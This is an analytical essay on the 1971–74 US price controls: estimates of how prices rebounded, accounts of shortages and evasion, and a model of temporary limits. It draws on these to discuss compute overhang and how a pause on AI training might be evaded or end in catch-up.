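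In the unemployment version of Blinder and Newton's model, the controls and their removal explain nearly all of that jump from 5.9 to 12.7 percent. For the income version, they put the share at a bit over half in their summary, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip, because the price levels they report for February and October 1974 imply about three-quarters.

Between June 1971 and June 1975, the controls barely changed average inflation but roughly doubled its variability. Blinder and Newton suspected that unpredictable inflation does more social harm than a high average rate, so they thought these swings might be the strongest argument against the controls.

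Buyers did benefit from the delay. In the unemployment version, where the whole effect eventually disappears, prices averaged about 1.7 percent below the no-controls level from August 1971 to October 1974, a total saving of roughly two-thirds of one month's spending on the goods and services concerned. The saving came largely out of profits and was worth less wherever the controlled product was hard to find.

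By the same arithmetic, unusually fast progress in the months after a training pause would not by itself show that the pause had made AI development faster or more dangerous overall.

### The share of the gap closed

The share of the gap closed is the fraction of the price reduction that disappears after the controls end. A share of 100 percent would mean that the controls had no lasting effect on the price level.

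Frye and Gordon (1981) made a second set of estimates in *Government Intervention in the Inflation Process*, using on-off variables and an economy-wide price index from 1954 to 1980. In their full equation, which includes demand, productivity, food and energy prices, the dollar, payroll taxes and the minimum wage, the controls lowered prices by 1.3 percent and the rebound was 1.6 percent. People often cite the paper for a larger effect, in which the controls lowered prices by about 3 percent by the end of 1972 and prices then returned roughly to their old level. Those figures come from two deliberately simple models, one of which explains inflation only by past inflation and the other only by the money supply.

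| Estimate | Largest reduction in prices | Rebound | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinder and Newton, unemployment version | 3.1% | 3.0% | 99% |
| Blinder and Newton, income version | 4.2% | 2.0% | 47% |
| Frye and Gordon, past inflation only | 3.1% | 2.5% | 78% |
| Frye and Gordon, money only | 3.3% | 3.1% | 93% |
| Frye and Gordon, full equation | 1.3% | 1.6% | 123% |
| Full equation with the share of prices controlled | 1.5% | 1.4% | 91% |

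The last row is the most useful check, because Frye and Gordon put Blinder and Newton's coverage series into their own equation and the result hardly changed. The other variables in the equation therefore seem to matter more than the measure of controls. The simple models give larger effects because their estimates for the controls include the effect of strong productivity growth in 1972, and their estimates for decontrol include the effect of the 1974 shocks.

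Five of the six shares lie between 78 and 123 percent, but they are less precise than that range suggests. In the full equation, the usual margin of error for the rebound runs from about 0.2 to 3.0 percent, so the catch-up could have been almost nothing or twice what the controls had held back. In the unemployment version, the margin for October 1974 is about 2.5 percentage points on either side of zero. The on-off variables also assume that the controls had no effect between the end of 1972 and the spring of 1974, a period that includes the second freeze and nearly all of Phase IV.

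### Food, oil and the dollar

Most of the rise in headline inflation had other causes, including food and oil prices. Bad weather in much of the world helped raise retail food prices by 20 percent in 1973 and another 12 percent in 1974. Blinder estimates that food added about 5 percentage points a year to inflation between mid-1973 and mid-1975, including its effect on wages. The price of imported crude oil quadrupled within a few months of October 1973, which raised consumer prices by about 3.5 percent.

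Leaving food and energy out of the price index removes only their direct effect. Used car prices rose at an annual rate of 38 percent between February and November 1974, after falling at a rate of 12 percent in the previous nine months. Blinder attributes this to the oil crisis and says used cars account for a significant part of the jump in prices other than food and energy. In an equation with no term for used cars and fuel, some of that jump would appear as catch-up after controls.

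The estimated effect also depends on which months are compared. Over calendar years, consumer prices without food and energy rose 3.0 percent in 1972 and 11.3 percent in 1974. Blinder's estimates imply that without the controls they would have risen 4.1 to 4.6 percent in 1972 and 8.2 to 9.6 percent in 1974. So this measure of inflation would have roughly doubled anyway, and the controls account for at most half of the increase.

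The dollar lost value in two stages between 1971 and 1973, which made imports more expensive and let American producers of competing goods charge more. When Frye and Gordon fitted their equation only to the years before the controls, it included no exchange rate and gave an apparent rebound of 3.1 percent. They calculated that the falling dollar accounted for 1.5 points of this, leaving about 1.6 percent.

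That correction depends on a judgement about timing. Frye and Gordon assumed that the controls had kept the weaker dollar from raising American prices, so they moved all of its effect into 1974 and later. But if the controls delayed those increases, the increases count as catch-up, and the controls would have held prices down by more than 1.3 percent. Adding 1.5 points to both the reduction and the rebound makes them 2.8 and 3.1 percent, in which case the controls had about twice the estimated effect on prices, though it was still temporary.

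### Money, and whether the controls encouraged too much of it

Rapid money growth could also have produced the inflation of 1973 and 1974. M1, which is cash plus checking deposits, grew 6.9 percent in 1971 and 7.4 percent in 1972, according to *Letter on Monetary Policy* (Burns 1973), a defence of the Federal Reserve by its chairman, Arthur Burns. Growth was faster at times, reaching an annual rate of 9.8 percent between December 1971 and March 1972 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis 1972).

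Changes in the money supply do not account for the estimated effect of the controls. In Frye and Gordon's money-only model, the controls still lowered prices by 3.3 percent. When Blinder and Newton added the growth of M2, a broader measure of money that includes savings deposits at banks, it explained nothing beyond what wages and demand already explained.

The controls may also have caused some of the money growth, a possibility close to one that Kosters and Ahalt raise. All these estimates compare prices with and without controls while holding demand, or the money supply, at its actual level. If the Federal Reserve was less cautious because the controls seemed to have beaten inflation, then without them both the money supply and prices would have been lower than the estimates assume. In that case the controls could have left prices higher in the long run, an effect that could not be detected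 with any of these equations.

Some evidence supports this. One participant in the discussion printed with *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited* recalled that Burns held the unorthodox view that price controls lowered inflation expectations. Burns wrote that monetary policy alone could not be expected to both hold down inflation and support growth in 1972, and that an effective wage-price programme was "urgently needed". Gordon (1980), in *Postwar Macroeconomics*, argues that spending should have grown more slowly under the controls, since prices were rising more slowly, but that the Federal Reserve let spending growth speed up. He suggests that officials may have thought the controls made caution unnecessary before the 1972 election.

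The timing counts against the idea that the controls led to easy money. According to Gordon, M2 growth peaked in mid-1971, before Nixon announced the controls, and he attributes the boom of 1972 and 1973 mostly to that earlier acceleration. M1 grew only slightly faster in 1972 than in 1971. Officials also had other reasons for easy money. Unemployment had reached about 6 percent, and *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* describes a common view that policymakers of the period believed in a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. It is also unclear whether Burns would have been much stricter without controls. Uneasy Money's *Arthur Burns and How Things Fell Apart in the 1970s* (2019) quotes an account by Karl Smith in which Burns thought strong unions made fighting inflation with tight money too damaging to the economy.

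A narrower version of the charge is more convincing. Uneasy Money's *Ralph Hawtrey Wrote the Book that Arthur Burns Should Have Read* (2019) accepts that stimulus under controls could raise output while the economy had spare capacity. By early 1973 little spare capacity was left, so more spending could only raise prices or cause shortages, and the blog faults Burns for not noticing. His own figures partly support him, since M1 growth slowed from an annual rate of 7.1 percent at the end of 1972 to 4.7 percent in early 1973. But it rose back to 6.9 percent the next quarter, and spending responds to money with a delay. The controls probably made it easier to continue an expansion already under way, but I know of no estimate in this literature of how much.

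### One episode and many equations

Small changes in method have greatly changed the estimates. According to Blinder and Newton, Gordon estimated in 1975 that nearly all of the effect had disappeared by late that year. When he repeated the analysis in 1977 with revised data, prices went from 2.4 percent below the predicted level at the end of 1972 to 3.7 percent above it in early 1975, a swing too large to be plausibly explained as catch-up. He then switched to on-off variables and found a 2 percent reduction in prices, followed by a full rebound. Robert Lanzillotti and two colleagues used three standard models to estimate the effect of the first freeze and Phase II. Using the forecasting method, they found that the controls lowered inflation by 3.6, 1.9 or 0.2 percentage points a year, depending on the model.

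The estimated effect also depends on the price index used. Inflation in the consumer price index had already fallen from 5.9 to 4.3 percent before August 1971, and early studies that used this index concluded that the controls had no special effect. Gordon prefers the consumer price measure in the national accounts. Excluding food and energy, that measure rose 4.5 percent a year just before the controls and 3.0 percent a year from their start until the end of 1972.

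All of these studies come from the 1970s and early 1980s. *From the Stagflation to the Great Inflation* (Goutsmedt 2020), a history of how economists have explained the period, finds that supply shocks and the inertia of inflation were central ideas at the time, and that an entirely new literature appeared in the 1990s. The equations in these studies reflect the earlier ideas, including in what they treat as a cause of inflation.

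The estimates cover only one mandatory peacetime programme. They can support a claim that this rebound was large, but even with refinement they can't establish a general rate at which the effects of temporary limits disappear. Frye and Gordon ran the same test on two gentler programmes, the wage guidelines of the Kennedy and Johnson years and President Jimmy Carter's pay standards of the late 1970s. Neither had a statistically significant effect on inflation, during the programme or afterwards.

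## Case reports of shortages and evasion

Price indexes cover goods on sale at recorded prices, so they leave out goods that were unavailable and can miss illegal sales. The evidence on shortages and illegal sales comes mostly from farmers, trade magazines, reporters and officials, who seldom counted what they saw. Kosters and Ahalt, who both worked for the Cost of Living Council, call most of the evidence on distortions "fragmentary and anecdotal".

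Many of the best-known stories involve no crime. A farmer who killed chicks because he would lose money raising them did not violate a price ceiling, and neither did a sawmill that shut for eight weeks. Under a limit on AI training, inspectors could likewise punish violations, but stopping any lawful way around the limit would require changing the rules.

### Cattle and chicks

The second freeze, in June 1973, did its worst damage in food. Farmers could legally charge any price, but wholesalers and shops refused to pay more while the freeze held down their own prices. Meanwhile, feed kept getting more expensive. Time's *Controls* reported that soybean meal in Georgia and Illinois had risen from $100 to $400 a ton in a year. Mississippi's agriculture commissioner told the magazine that chicken cost about 49 cents a pound to produce and sold for 40 cents. Poultry industry leaders complained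 that the freeze had also locked in the lowest retail price for chicken in 90 days.

Farmers gassed, drowned and suffocated a million chicks, according to Time, and sold their laying hens. Others sent pregnant sows and old dairy cows to slaughter. All of this was legal. Time gave no source for the million, which was roughly three hours' production for American farms that then raised about 3 billion chickens a year for meat. The loss of hens and sows probably mattered more, since they would have produced more animals, but Time gave no figures for them. Senator Edmund Muskie described the same squeeze on poultry producers in Maine. The Senate was then considering an amendment that would have forced officials to adjust food controls whenever the agriculture secretary certified that supplies would otherwise fall too low.

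Carl Albert, the Speaker of the House and an Oklahoman, said that many farmers and ranchers kept cattle out of feedlots and slaughterhouses in the hope of a better price after the freeze, according to Lowitt (2011). The government released other food from the freeze in July but kept its ceiling on beef until September, which gave cattle owners a reason to wait. Yergin and Stanislaw (1997), in *Nixon, Price Controls, and the Gold Standard*, add that shoppers emptied supermarket shelves. None of these accounts gives slaughter figures, so it is hard to know how much of the beef shortage came from ranchers holding back cattle and how much from shoppers stocking up.

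Sellers hold back goods as much because a price ceiling will end as because of the ceiling itself. If they know that the limit is temporary and their goods will keep, some will wait until it is lifted. An AI company that built up a compute overhang during a training pause would be doing much the same, without breaking any rules.

### Selling where the ceiling did not apply

Exports were exempt from the controls. Whenever the world price of a product rose above its American ceiling, a trader could buy at the ceiling, sell abroad and legally keep the difference. Kosters and Ahalt first saw this with cattle hides, during the 90-day freeze of 1971. It happened with lumber, zinc and molasses in 1972, and with many more products in 1973, including metals, petrochemicals and fertiliser.

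Fertiliser is the clearest example of officials lifting a control because of its effects. American farmers needed fertiliser to grow more food, which was supposed to lower food prices, but foreign buyers could pay more than the ceiling price. The council removed the ceiling so that domestic buyers could compete. Kosters and Ahalt's account supports the claim that the controls encouraged exports, but it gives no tonnages, so it can't be used to estimate how much fertiliser left the country because of them.

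The alternative was to control exports too, and in the summer of 1973 the government temporarily banned exports of soybeans and cottonseed to bring down the price of animal feed. Japan bought nearly all its soybeans from the United States, and its officials were furious, as were European customers who said the Americans had broken long-term contracts. A country that limited AI training on its own would also have to decide whether to control exports, since companies could rent chips abroad or smuggle them there.

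Companies also found ways around the controls within the country. Factories had to sell their leftover steel scrap at controlled prices, but junk dealers were exempt because officials could not inspect every scrapyard. So some factories stopped selling scrap for money and bartered it for scarce steel products, such as the bars that reinforce concrete. Some companies reportedly shipped scrap to their own distant steelworks rather than sell it locally at the controlled price and buy the same amount elsewhere at the uncontrolled price.

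In the autumn of 1973, copper from American producers cost 60 cents a pound, scrap copper cost 77 cents, and imported copper cost more than a dollar. Manufacturers could base their own prices on whichever price they had paid, so two identical copper products could have quite different legal prices. Buyers with an established supplier of the 60-cent copper had good reason to buy all they were offered, even if they didn't need it.

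Black markets were the plainly illegal form of evasion. Purchasing managers and trade publications often reported them in late 1973, and the New York Times described one in textile yarn in January 1974. Black-market prices are a poor guide to how far a ceiling was below the market price. Econlib's *Price Controls* explains that they can exceed even the free-market price, because buyers are desperate and both sides risk a penalty.

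### Changing the product

A firm that could not raise a price could sometimes change what it sold. By 1973 many factories were running at full capacity, and the rules did not let them raise the price of a barely profitable product and lower another to compensate, so they made less of the barely profitable products. Some buyers had to switch to better paper because the cheaper grades had run out. The worst steel shortages were in plain products such as reinforcing bars, roof bolts for mines and baling wire, where import competition had earlier been strong. Kosters and Ahalt describe these shifts without measuring them. The shifts were lawful, and a strong boom would have caused some of them anyway.

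There is very little evidence that firms cut size or quality. In 2023 a former grocery clerk, commenting on a post at the economics website Econlib, recalled that coffee cans shrank from 16 ounces to 14 and then to 12 while the price stayed the same. That raised the price per ounce by a third, and the clerk said it was a violation. But this is one person's memory after fifty years. Another reader remembered candy bars shrinking when comic books cost 12 cents, which was in the 1960s, before the controls. This suggests that manufacturers also shrank products without price controls.

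Some firms raised their costs instead. Higher wages could justify a higher price and reduce profits that might otherwise exceed the limit. In 1973 the council heard of at least one pay rise that an employer seemed to have given mainly for that reason.

### Lumber

The controls first caused serious trouble in the lumber industry, where several of these responses occurred together. Builders started about 2.35 million homes in 1972, roughly a third more than in the best year of the 1960s. The government controlled the price of lumber but not of logs. The Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency, took in $66 million from its timber that year, about a quarter more than in 1971, for a smaller volume of logs. A mill that bought logs could use the higher cost to justify a higher price. A company that cut its own trees often had no such cost to justify an increase, even though it sold the same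 boards in the same market.

Dwight Curran, writing in a lumber trade magazine, passed on stories of how mills coped with the limit on profits. One mill cut the price of a very profitable product and then reduced production of it to one shift a week. Others closed a shift when profits got too high, and one supposedly shut for eight weeks of maintenance. Those responses were legal, but Curran had also heard that some mills raised their prices illegally. He named no mills and gave no quantities, and his readers wanted the controls gone.

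The percentage markup rule also gave lumber dealers a reason to add middlemen. If each wholesaler added 10 percent, boards that left the mill at $100 would cost $110 after one wholesaler and $121 after two. The Price Commission said it had found widespread illegal or unorthodox pricing in lumber and plywood, including markup violations. Those findings are consistent with extra resales, but also with ordinary overcharging.

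Officials responded by controlling more firms. In 1972 they brought lumber retailers back under the controls. Ross Kincaid, who ran a trade association, protested that the price increases had come from the mills. The commission also lowered the reporting threshold for wood companies from $50 million in annual sales to $5 million. This added about 1,000 firms, and the commission said that hundreds of them failed to report.

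Wider coverage did not hold lumber prices down for long. According to Resources' *The Forest and the Trees*, they rose more than 60 percent in about three months in early 1973. The rules had loosened by then, so this is not a clean test of the wider coverage. Lumber prices had also jumped by more than 50 percent in late 1968 and early 1969, and by about 40 percent in early 1971, before the general controls existed, and builders had trouble finding lumber each time. The controls therefore did not create the volatility, though they made it harder to manage. Kosters and Ahalt think removing the controls in 1972 might have helped supply more than tightening them.

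### Did narrow coverage cause the evasion?

VQR attributes "considerable fringe evasion" to Phase II's focus on the largest firms, but gives no figures. If that explanation is right, a limit that applies only to the biggest AI companies would mostly push training into smaller ones.

One way to check is to compare the five stages of the controls. The table's shares of the consumer price index under control are estimates from *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*.

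| Stage | Share of prices controlled | Market conditions | Main reports of evasion or disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First freeze | 91% | Weak demand, high unemployment | Few violations in spot checks; some hides sold abroad |
| Phase II | 55% by December 1972 | Recovery; housing boom | Mostly lumber and construction |
| Phase III | 48% | Strong boom; food prices rising fast | Few violations in large firms' reports |
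| Second freeze | 91% | Strong boom; very expensive feed | Farmers killed or held back animals |
| Phase IV | 43% | Scarce materials, then scarce oil | Barter, black markets and overcharging for petrol |

The 1971 and 1973 freezes covered the same share of prices, but the first went smoothly and the second was a fiasco. Strong demand and rising costs can explain the difference, because they left many more ceilings below the market price in 1973.

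The length of the programme may also have mattered. By 1973 the public had become cynical about the controls, according to VQR, and exposing a violator no longer brought much shame. Businesses had also learned to push for the highest prices they could get during Phase II, so that any future freeze would lock in a higher level. But the hide exports began within the programme's first 90 days, and lumber was in trouble in 1972 while most industries under the same rules were not. For both hides and lumber, the ceiling was well below what some buyers would pay.

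During Phase III, mandatory controls covered only a few sectors, and most firms monitored their own compliance. Even so, when officials reviewed reports from nearly 500 large firms for the first four months of 1973, they found only three whose costs had not risen enough to justify their price increases. This is evidence against widespread cheating by large firms, but it can't settle VQR's claim, because small firms did not file these reports and the large ones supplied their own figures.

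The controls' uneven treatment of different stages of production seems to have mattered more than their uneven treatment of large and small firms. Logs and feed were exempt, for example, while lumber and chicken were controlled. Firch (1975), in *Inflation, Price Controls and Marketing Margins*, argues that the exemption for raw farm products was a primary reason Phase III failed. Food companies could legally pass on the higher cost of ingredients, so they did not have to cheat. Firch doubts that any design could have avoided the problem, because rules flexible enough to prevent shortages are also too flexible to hold down prices.

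The Second World War provides better evidence for broad coverage. *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* (1987) finds less evasion in Britain, where the government controlled every stage of production and limited the range of products. Britain also put relatively more resources into enforcement, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of broad coverage and stronger enforcement. Few peacetime governments would want controls this extensive.

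I think demand best explains when evasion grew, and gaps in the rules explain what form it took. If so, companies could evade a training pause even though few of them work at the frontier. Few small firms could afford a frontier training run, so the kind of fringe evasion VQR describes may be a minor problem. But a large company could run its training abroad, stay just under a threshold or report training as inference, and would have the most reason to do so when compute was most valuable.

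### The officials' reply

Former officials and some economists think the stories exaggerate the problems. C. Jackson Grayson, who chaired the Price Commission, recalled "horror stories" that peanut butter, applesauce, lumber and frozen foods would all disappear under tight controls, in a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek. Kosters and Ahalt found that evidence of shortages in the first year was mostly limited to lumber and a few special cases. They attributed much of the later trouble to world markets and a domestic boom. In a boom, suppliers often make regular customers wait instead of raising prices, so a price ceiling is not necessarily the cause of long delivery times and empty warehouses.

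Kosters and Ahalt also point out that production and other broad measures of the economy showed no pronounced damage from the controls. That is a fair answer to the claim that the programme wrecked the economy, but it is less convincing about 1973. Three business associations surveyed their members late that year, and each produced a long list of scarce materials. Bill Conerly, another commenter at Econlib, checked a survey of slow deliveries to manufacturers that goes back to 1948 and found that 1973 was the worst year, far worse than 2021. Kosters and Ahalt accept that shortages were so unusually widespread in 1973 that the controls had probably made them worse. Fear of shortages added to demand, as builders took early delivery of reinforcing bars and other buyers stored propane.

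The second freeze complicates this defence. It was a mistake, and the administration's own economists had expected it to do more harm than good, so it is a poor guide to how well-run controls perform. But the same government imposed it under political pressure, and any temporary limit carries the risk of a similar decision.

In *Drastic Measures*, a history of American controls since colonial times, Rockoff (1984) accepts that controls have side effects, including black markets. He concludes that temporary controls can still do more good than harm, because they may reduce the unemployment and lost output that usually come with bringing inflation down. On that view, shortages have to be weighed against these benefits.

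### Oil, the control that outlived the programme

The controls on oil continued after the others ended in April 1974. They had created two prices for the same crude. "Old oil", broadly what existing American wells had produced in 1972, had a ceiling, at first $4.25 a barrel, while newly developed oil could sell for more. This was meant to deny windfalls to the owners of existing wells while still rewarding new drilling. World prices then rose from about $3 to $11. Some refiners had access to old oil while others had to buy at the world price, according to Econlib. Old and new oil were physically identical, so a seller could gain a lot by labeling old oil as new in the paperwork.

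A gap that large would have ruined many refiners that had no old oil, so the government spread the cheap oil among them with rules on who got how much crude and fuel, and at what price. A refiner using equal amounts of old oil at $4.25 and imported oil at $11 would have an average cost of about $7.60, so it could sell petrol for less than if it used only imported oil. Drivers therefore had less reason to save fuel. Yergin and Stanislaw conclude that American producers were in effect subsidising imports, which was the opposite of what the country wanted during an embargo. They cite an estimate that routine reporting alone took 200,000 respondents in the industry about five million hours a year.

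Fuel shortages varied widely between states. Truth on the Market's *Baby Chicks, Gas Lines, and the War on Prices* cites a survey by the motorists' association AAA in which more than 90 percent of petrol stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts were rationing fuel, while none in Idaho, Montana, Utah or Wyoming reported a problem. The national shortfall was only about 9 percent. Without a price ceiling, stations in Connecticut could have outbid those in Idaho for some of their fuel.

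According to VQR, the oil programme's unstated purpose from the start was to keep independent refiners and petrol sellers in business. The programme favoured small refiners, and investors built tiny "tea kettle" refineries that made sense only because of the subsidised crude. Ending the controls then threatened these firms. A compute limit that exempted smaller AI developers or reserved a share of chips for them could give them a similar reason to oppose ending it.

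The programme's one benefit was that it gave the country time to adjust before consumers felt the full increase in world prices. But removing it meant deliberately making people pay more. President Ford's 1975 plan for gradual decontrol was expected to cost each household about $30 a year by the end of 1977. Many people also suspected the oil companies of conspiracy. Queues at petrol stations returned in 1979. Only a gradual phase-out had begun by then, though VQR dates the programme's end to that year. President Ronald Reagan removed the last oil price controls in January 1981, more than nine years after a freeze that was supposed to last 90 days.

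Other rules lasted longer. The 1973 fuel crisis led to a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which remained until 1995, and to fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975. Econlib blames the controls for both, arguing that cheap petrol encouraged people to buy inefficient cars and the government then had to limit fuel use. The embargo alone would have been reason enough for some kind of fuel-saving law, but the artificially low price made one easier to justify.

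## Economic theory of temporary limits and rebounds

Nixon limited prices, whereas a training pause would limit a quantity. Either limit can cut sales by the same amount, but customers have much less reason to report a seller who evades a quantity limit.

### A price ceiling and a quantity limit in one market

Suppose each buyer wants one unit of a good. When Q units are for sale, the last buyer will pay up to 100 − Q dollars, and the last unit costs Q dollars to supply. Without a limit, 50 units sell at $50 each.

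A price ceiling of $40 makes the last ten of 50 units unprofitable, so sellers offer only 40. At that price 60 people want one, which leaves a shortage of 20. A quantity limit of 40 units cuts sales by as much but leaves no shortage, because the price rises to $60 and only 40 people want to buy. The last unit is then worth $60 to its buyer and costs $40 to make.

Both limits prevent ten sales in which the buyer valued the good above its cost, a total loss of $100. A ceiling can do more damage because it doesn't determine which 40 of the 60 willing buyers get the good. If the 40 are chosen at random, the average buyer served values the good at $70 instead of $80, which loses another $400. A quantity limit avoids this second loss by making every buyer pay more, and the extra money goes to whoever owns the permitted units. Under a training pause, the companies with the best existing models could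 benefit, since rivals could not overtake them with a larger run.

Sellers facing the ceiling could get $60 for each of their 40 units, so they could make up to $800 more without producing anything extra. In 1973, sellers captured gains like this by overcharging, bartering and exporting. Under the quantity limit, the 40 legal units already sell for what buyers will pay, so the illegal profit comes from making more units. The 41st would earn nearly $20, and the profit on each further unit shrinks until it disappears at the 50th, for a total of $100.

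That is much less than $800, but the evasion is also harder to detect. Customers who pay more than the legal price have a reason to complain, as many did during the 90-day freeze, but the buyer of an illegal 41st unit is happy to have it. Regulators enforcing a training pause would therefore have to rely on inspections and on reports from rivals and company staff. The total of $100 also depends on the straight lines in the example. If the company with the best model wins most of the customers, one forbidden training run could be worth far more than the average permitted one.

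A price ceiling also gives sellers a reason to put less into each unit, while a quantity limit gives them a reason to put in more. If the law caps the FLOP in a training run, a company will look for algorithms that get more capability out of each operation. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calculates that at one estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader had stopped. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, though automated research could speed up progress. He suggests that the compute rules could tighten over time to account for better algorithms, since a fixed cap would permit steadily more capable models.

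### A general model of rebound

A simple model of what happens after a temporary limit needs the variable under the limit, the path it would otherwise have followed, and a speed of return. The gap between the two paths n months after the limit ends is:

gap = L + (D − L) × (1 − k)ⁿ

D is the gap on the day the limit ends, and L is the part of it that never closes. The rest shrinks by a fraction k each month. The share of the gap that eventually closes is (D − L) / D.

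L depends on what happened to the causes of growth while the limit was in force. If they continued as before, L is zero and the variable eventually returns to its old path. If they stopped, L equals D and growth resumes from a lower level. Wages and other costs mostly kept rising under the controls, which helps explain why most estimates for 1974 show prices returning most or all of the way to their old path.

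For AI, suppose capability would rise by one point a month without a pause, a one-year pause stops that rise completely, and a fifth of the recoverable gap closes each month afterwards. These numbers are invented to show how much depends on L.

| Causes of progress during the pause | Lasting gap | Share of the gap closed | Progress in the first month afterwards | Time to make up the 12 missed points |
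|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 0 points | 100% | 3.4 points | About 4.5 months |
| Continue at half speed | 6 points | 50% | 2.2 points | About 7 months |
| Stop | 12 points | 0% | 1 point | 12 months |

In the first row, the models that would have arrived at the end of the year arrive about four and a half months late. Developers also take four and a half months, instead of twelve, to pass through the levels in between. The world gets more time in total but less time with each new generation of models.

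### The compute overhang argument

Critics of a pause think safety researchers learn most from models just short of dangerous, so they fear that a pause would waste time if it meant spending a year on weaker models and then rushing through the stronger ones. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, proposes measuring a compute overhang by how many times larger the leading companies' next training run could be.

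AI Impacts describes two simple models of what a company does after a pause. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so the pause delays everything by its own length (the last row of the table). In the other, the company catches up to where it would have been (the first row). AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but does not know where.

We can estimate how easily companies would catch up after a pause by asking how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, a company can catch up by buying or switching on chips. If it would have been much worse, the company would also have to make up the missing years of research. Catching up also depends on whether a company could run a training job many times larger than any before it without wasting most of the compute. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would probably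 go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier.

Progress in AI also leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, and help with research. A pause interrupts this process, which makes a full catch-up less likely. The help with research was mostly still to come in 2023 and matters far more now, so a pause on new models would interrupt more today than it would have then. During the pause, however, researchers could still use existing models to improve algorithms.

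*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, argues more broadly that developers would only partly catch up after a pause. The supply of chips, algorithms, engineering tools and trained staff responds to demand from AI companies. If a pause reduced that demand, chipmakers would invest less and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the lost work also has to happen in sequence, so more money later could not fully make up for the delay. The essay also argues that a rebound reduces the time safety researchers have with strong models only if it is much faster than the progress it replaces. If developers would have needed two years to make the same progress without a pause, the rebound would have to take only months to do much harm.

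A commenter on the essay disagreed and estimated that the first training run after a three-year pause could be effectively about 32,000 times larger. The estimate multiplies a 64-fold gain in compute for the same money from better graphics chips, another 64-fold gain from better algorithms, and an 8-fold increase in budgets. The chip figure looks too high because it assumes a new generation of Nvidia's consumer cards every year, and they have come about two years apart. The calculation also assumes that a pause would barely affect chip design, research and budgets, which is the point in dispute. Even so, a much smaller multiple would be a big jump in a single step.

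The best reply to the essay is that a realistic pause would cover only the largest runs. Companies would still need chips to serve customers, and researchers could still work on smaller models. A training pause is therefore closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

### Rebounds in other technologies

History might show how often technologies catch up after an interruption. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, searched a database of 135 technology cost and production records and 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in total. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then a burst that returned to the old trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something external, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the burst. He also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later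 allowed.

His answer was no, with one partial exception, the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime. A jet-powered car then broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people spent much money on the record, so nobody had hurried to put a jet engine in a car.

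Optical cables are a closer match because their performance stalled and then jumped back to its trend. But the delay came from the technology itself, since the next generation needed three separate changes to work together. Prohibition is more like a pause imposed by law. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while general industrial methods improved, so brewers and distillers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger found no usable cost data, only figures showing that people drank less after the ban than before it.

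Few of the several hundred graphs seem to include a pause imposed by an outside event, so they could not have shown many rebounds and are weaker evidence against overhang than their number suggests. The land speed record also fits the rebound model well. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines, which were the main cause of progress, kept improving while the record stood still.

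Heninger thinks AI is different because it is a major market for the chips it uses, so restricting AI would slow chip progress as well. A commenter at AI Impacts drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier developers pause. Both can be partly right, because cheaper chips would still arrive during a pause, but probably later than without one.

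Another commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the major powers' warships. After the limits lapsed, the US Navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945. Heninger found signs of a rebound for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the tonnage figures were too unreliable to use, and in any case the United States was building ships for a war. The treaty is more useful as an example of how governments get around a quantity limit. According to an account quoted in the discussion of Heninger's post, the Americans got more performance out of the permitted weight, the British used a loophole, the Italians misstated their ships' weights, and Japan left the treaty.

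Heninger also doubts that temporary bans usually end cleanly. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. Oil price controls outlasted the freeze of 1971 in much the same way. If a training pause turned into permanent testing rules, companies might never be able to catch up all at once. Heninger still considers overhang plausible and harmful, but not the most likely result.

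### Pausing training or freezing chips

A training pause lets chips accumulate. A freeze on chip purchases stops the companies it covers from accumulating them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a formal model that helps show why this matters. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. Their two main equations are:

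Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for how good the algorithms are. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve, which depends on E, the compute researchers use for experiments, and on how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of E. If F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of its input multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, then halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

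The evidence for the model is limited. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the algorithms stay nearly the same while training compute varies. In these families, the relationship between time horizon and training compute was close to a power law, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive.

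The equations used to study a slowdown in compute spending can also describe a pause. During a training pause, C stays at the cap while E keeps growing, so algorithms improve as fast as they would have without the pause. When the pause ends, C jumps to where it would have been, and the whole gap closes. If companies had used their idle training chips for experiments, algorithms would be ahead of schedule, and models would for a while be more capable than if there had been no pause.

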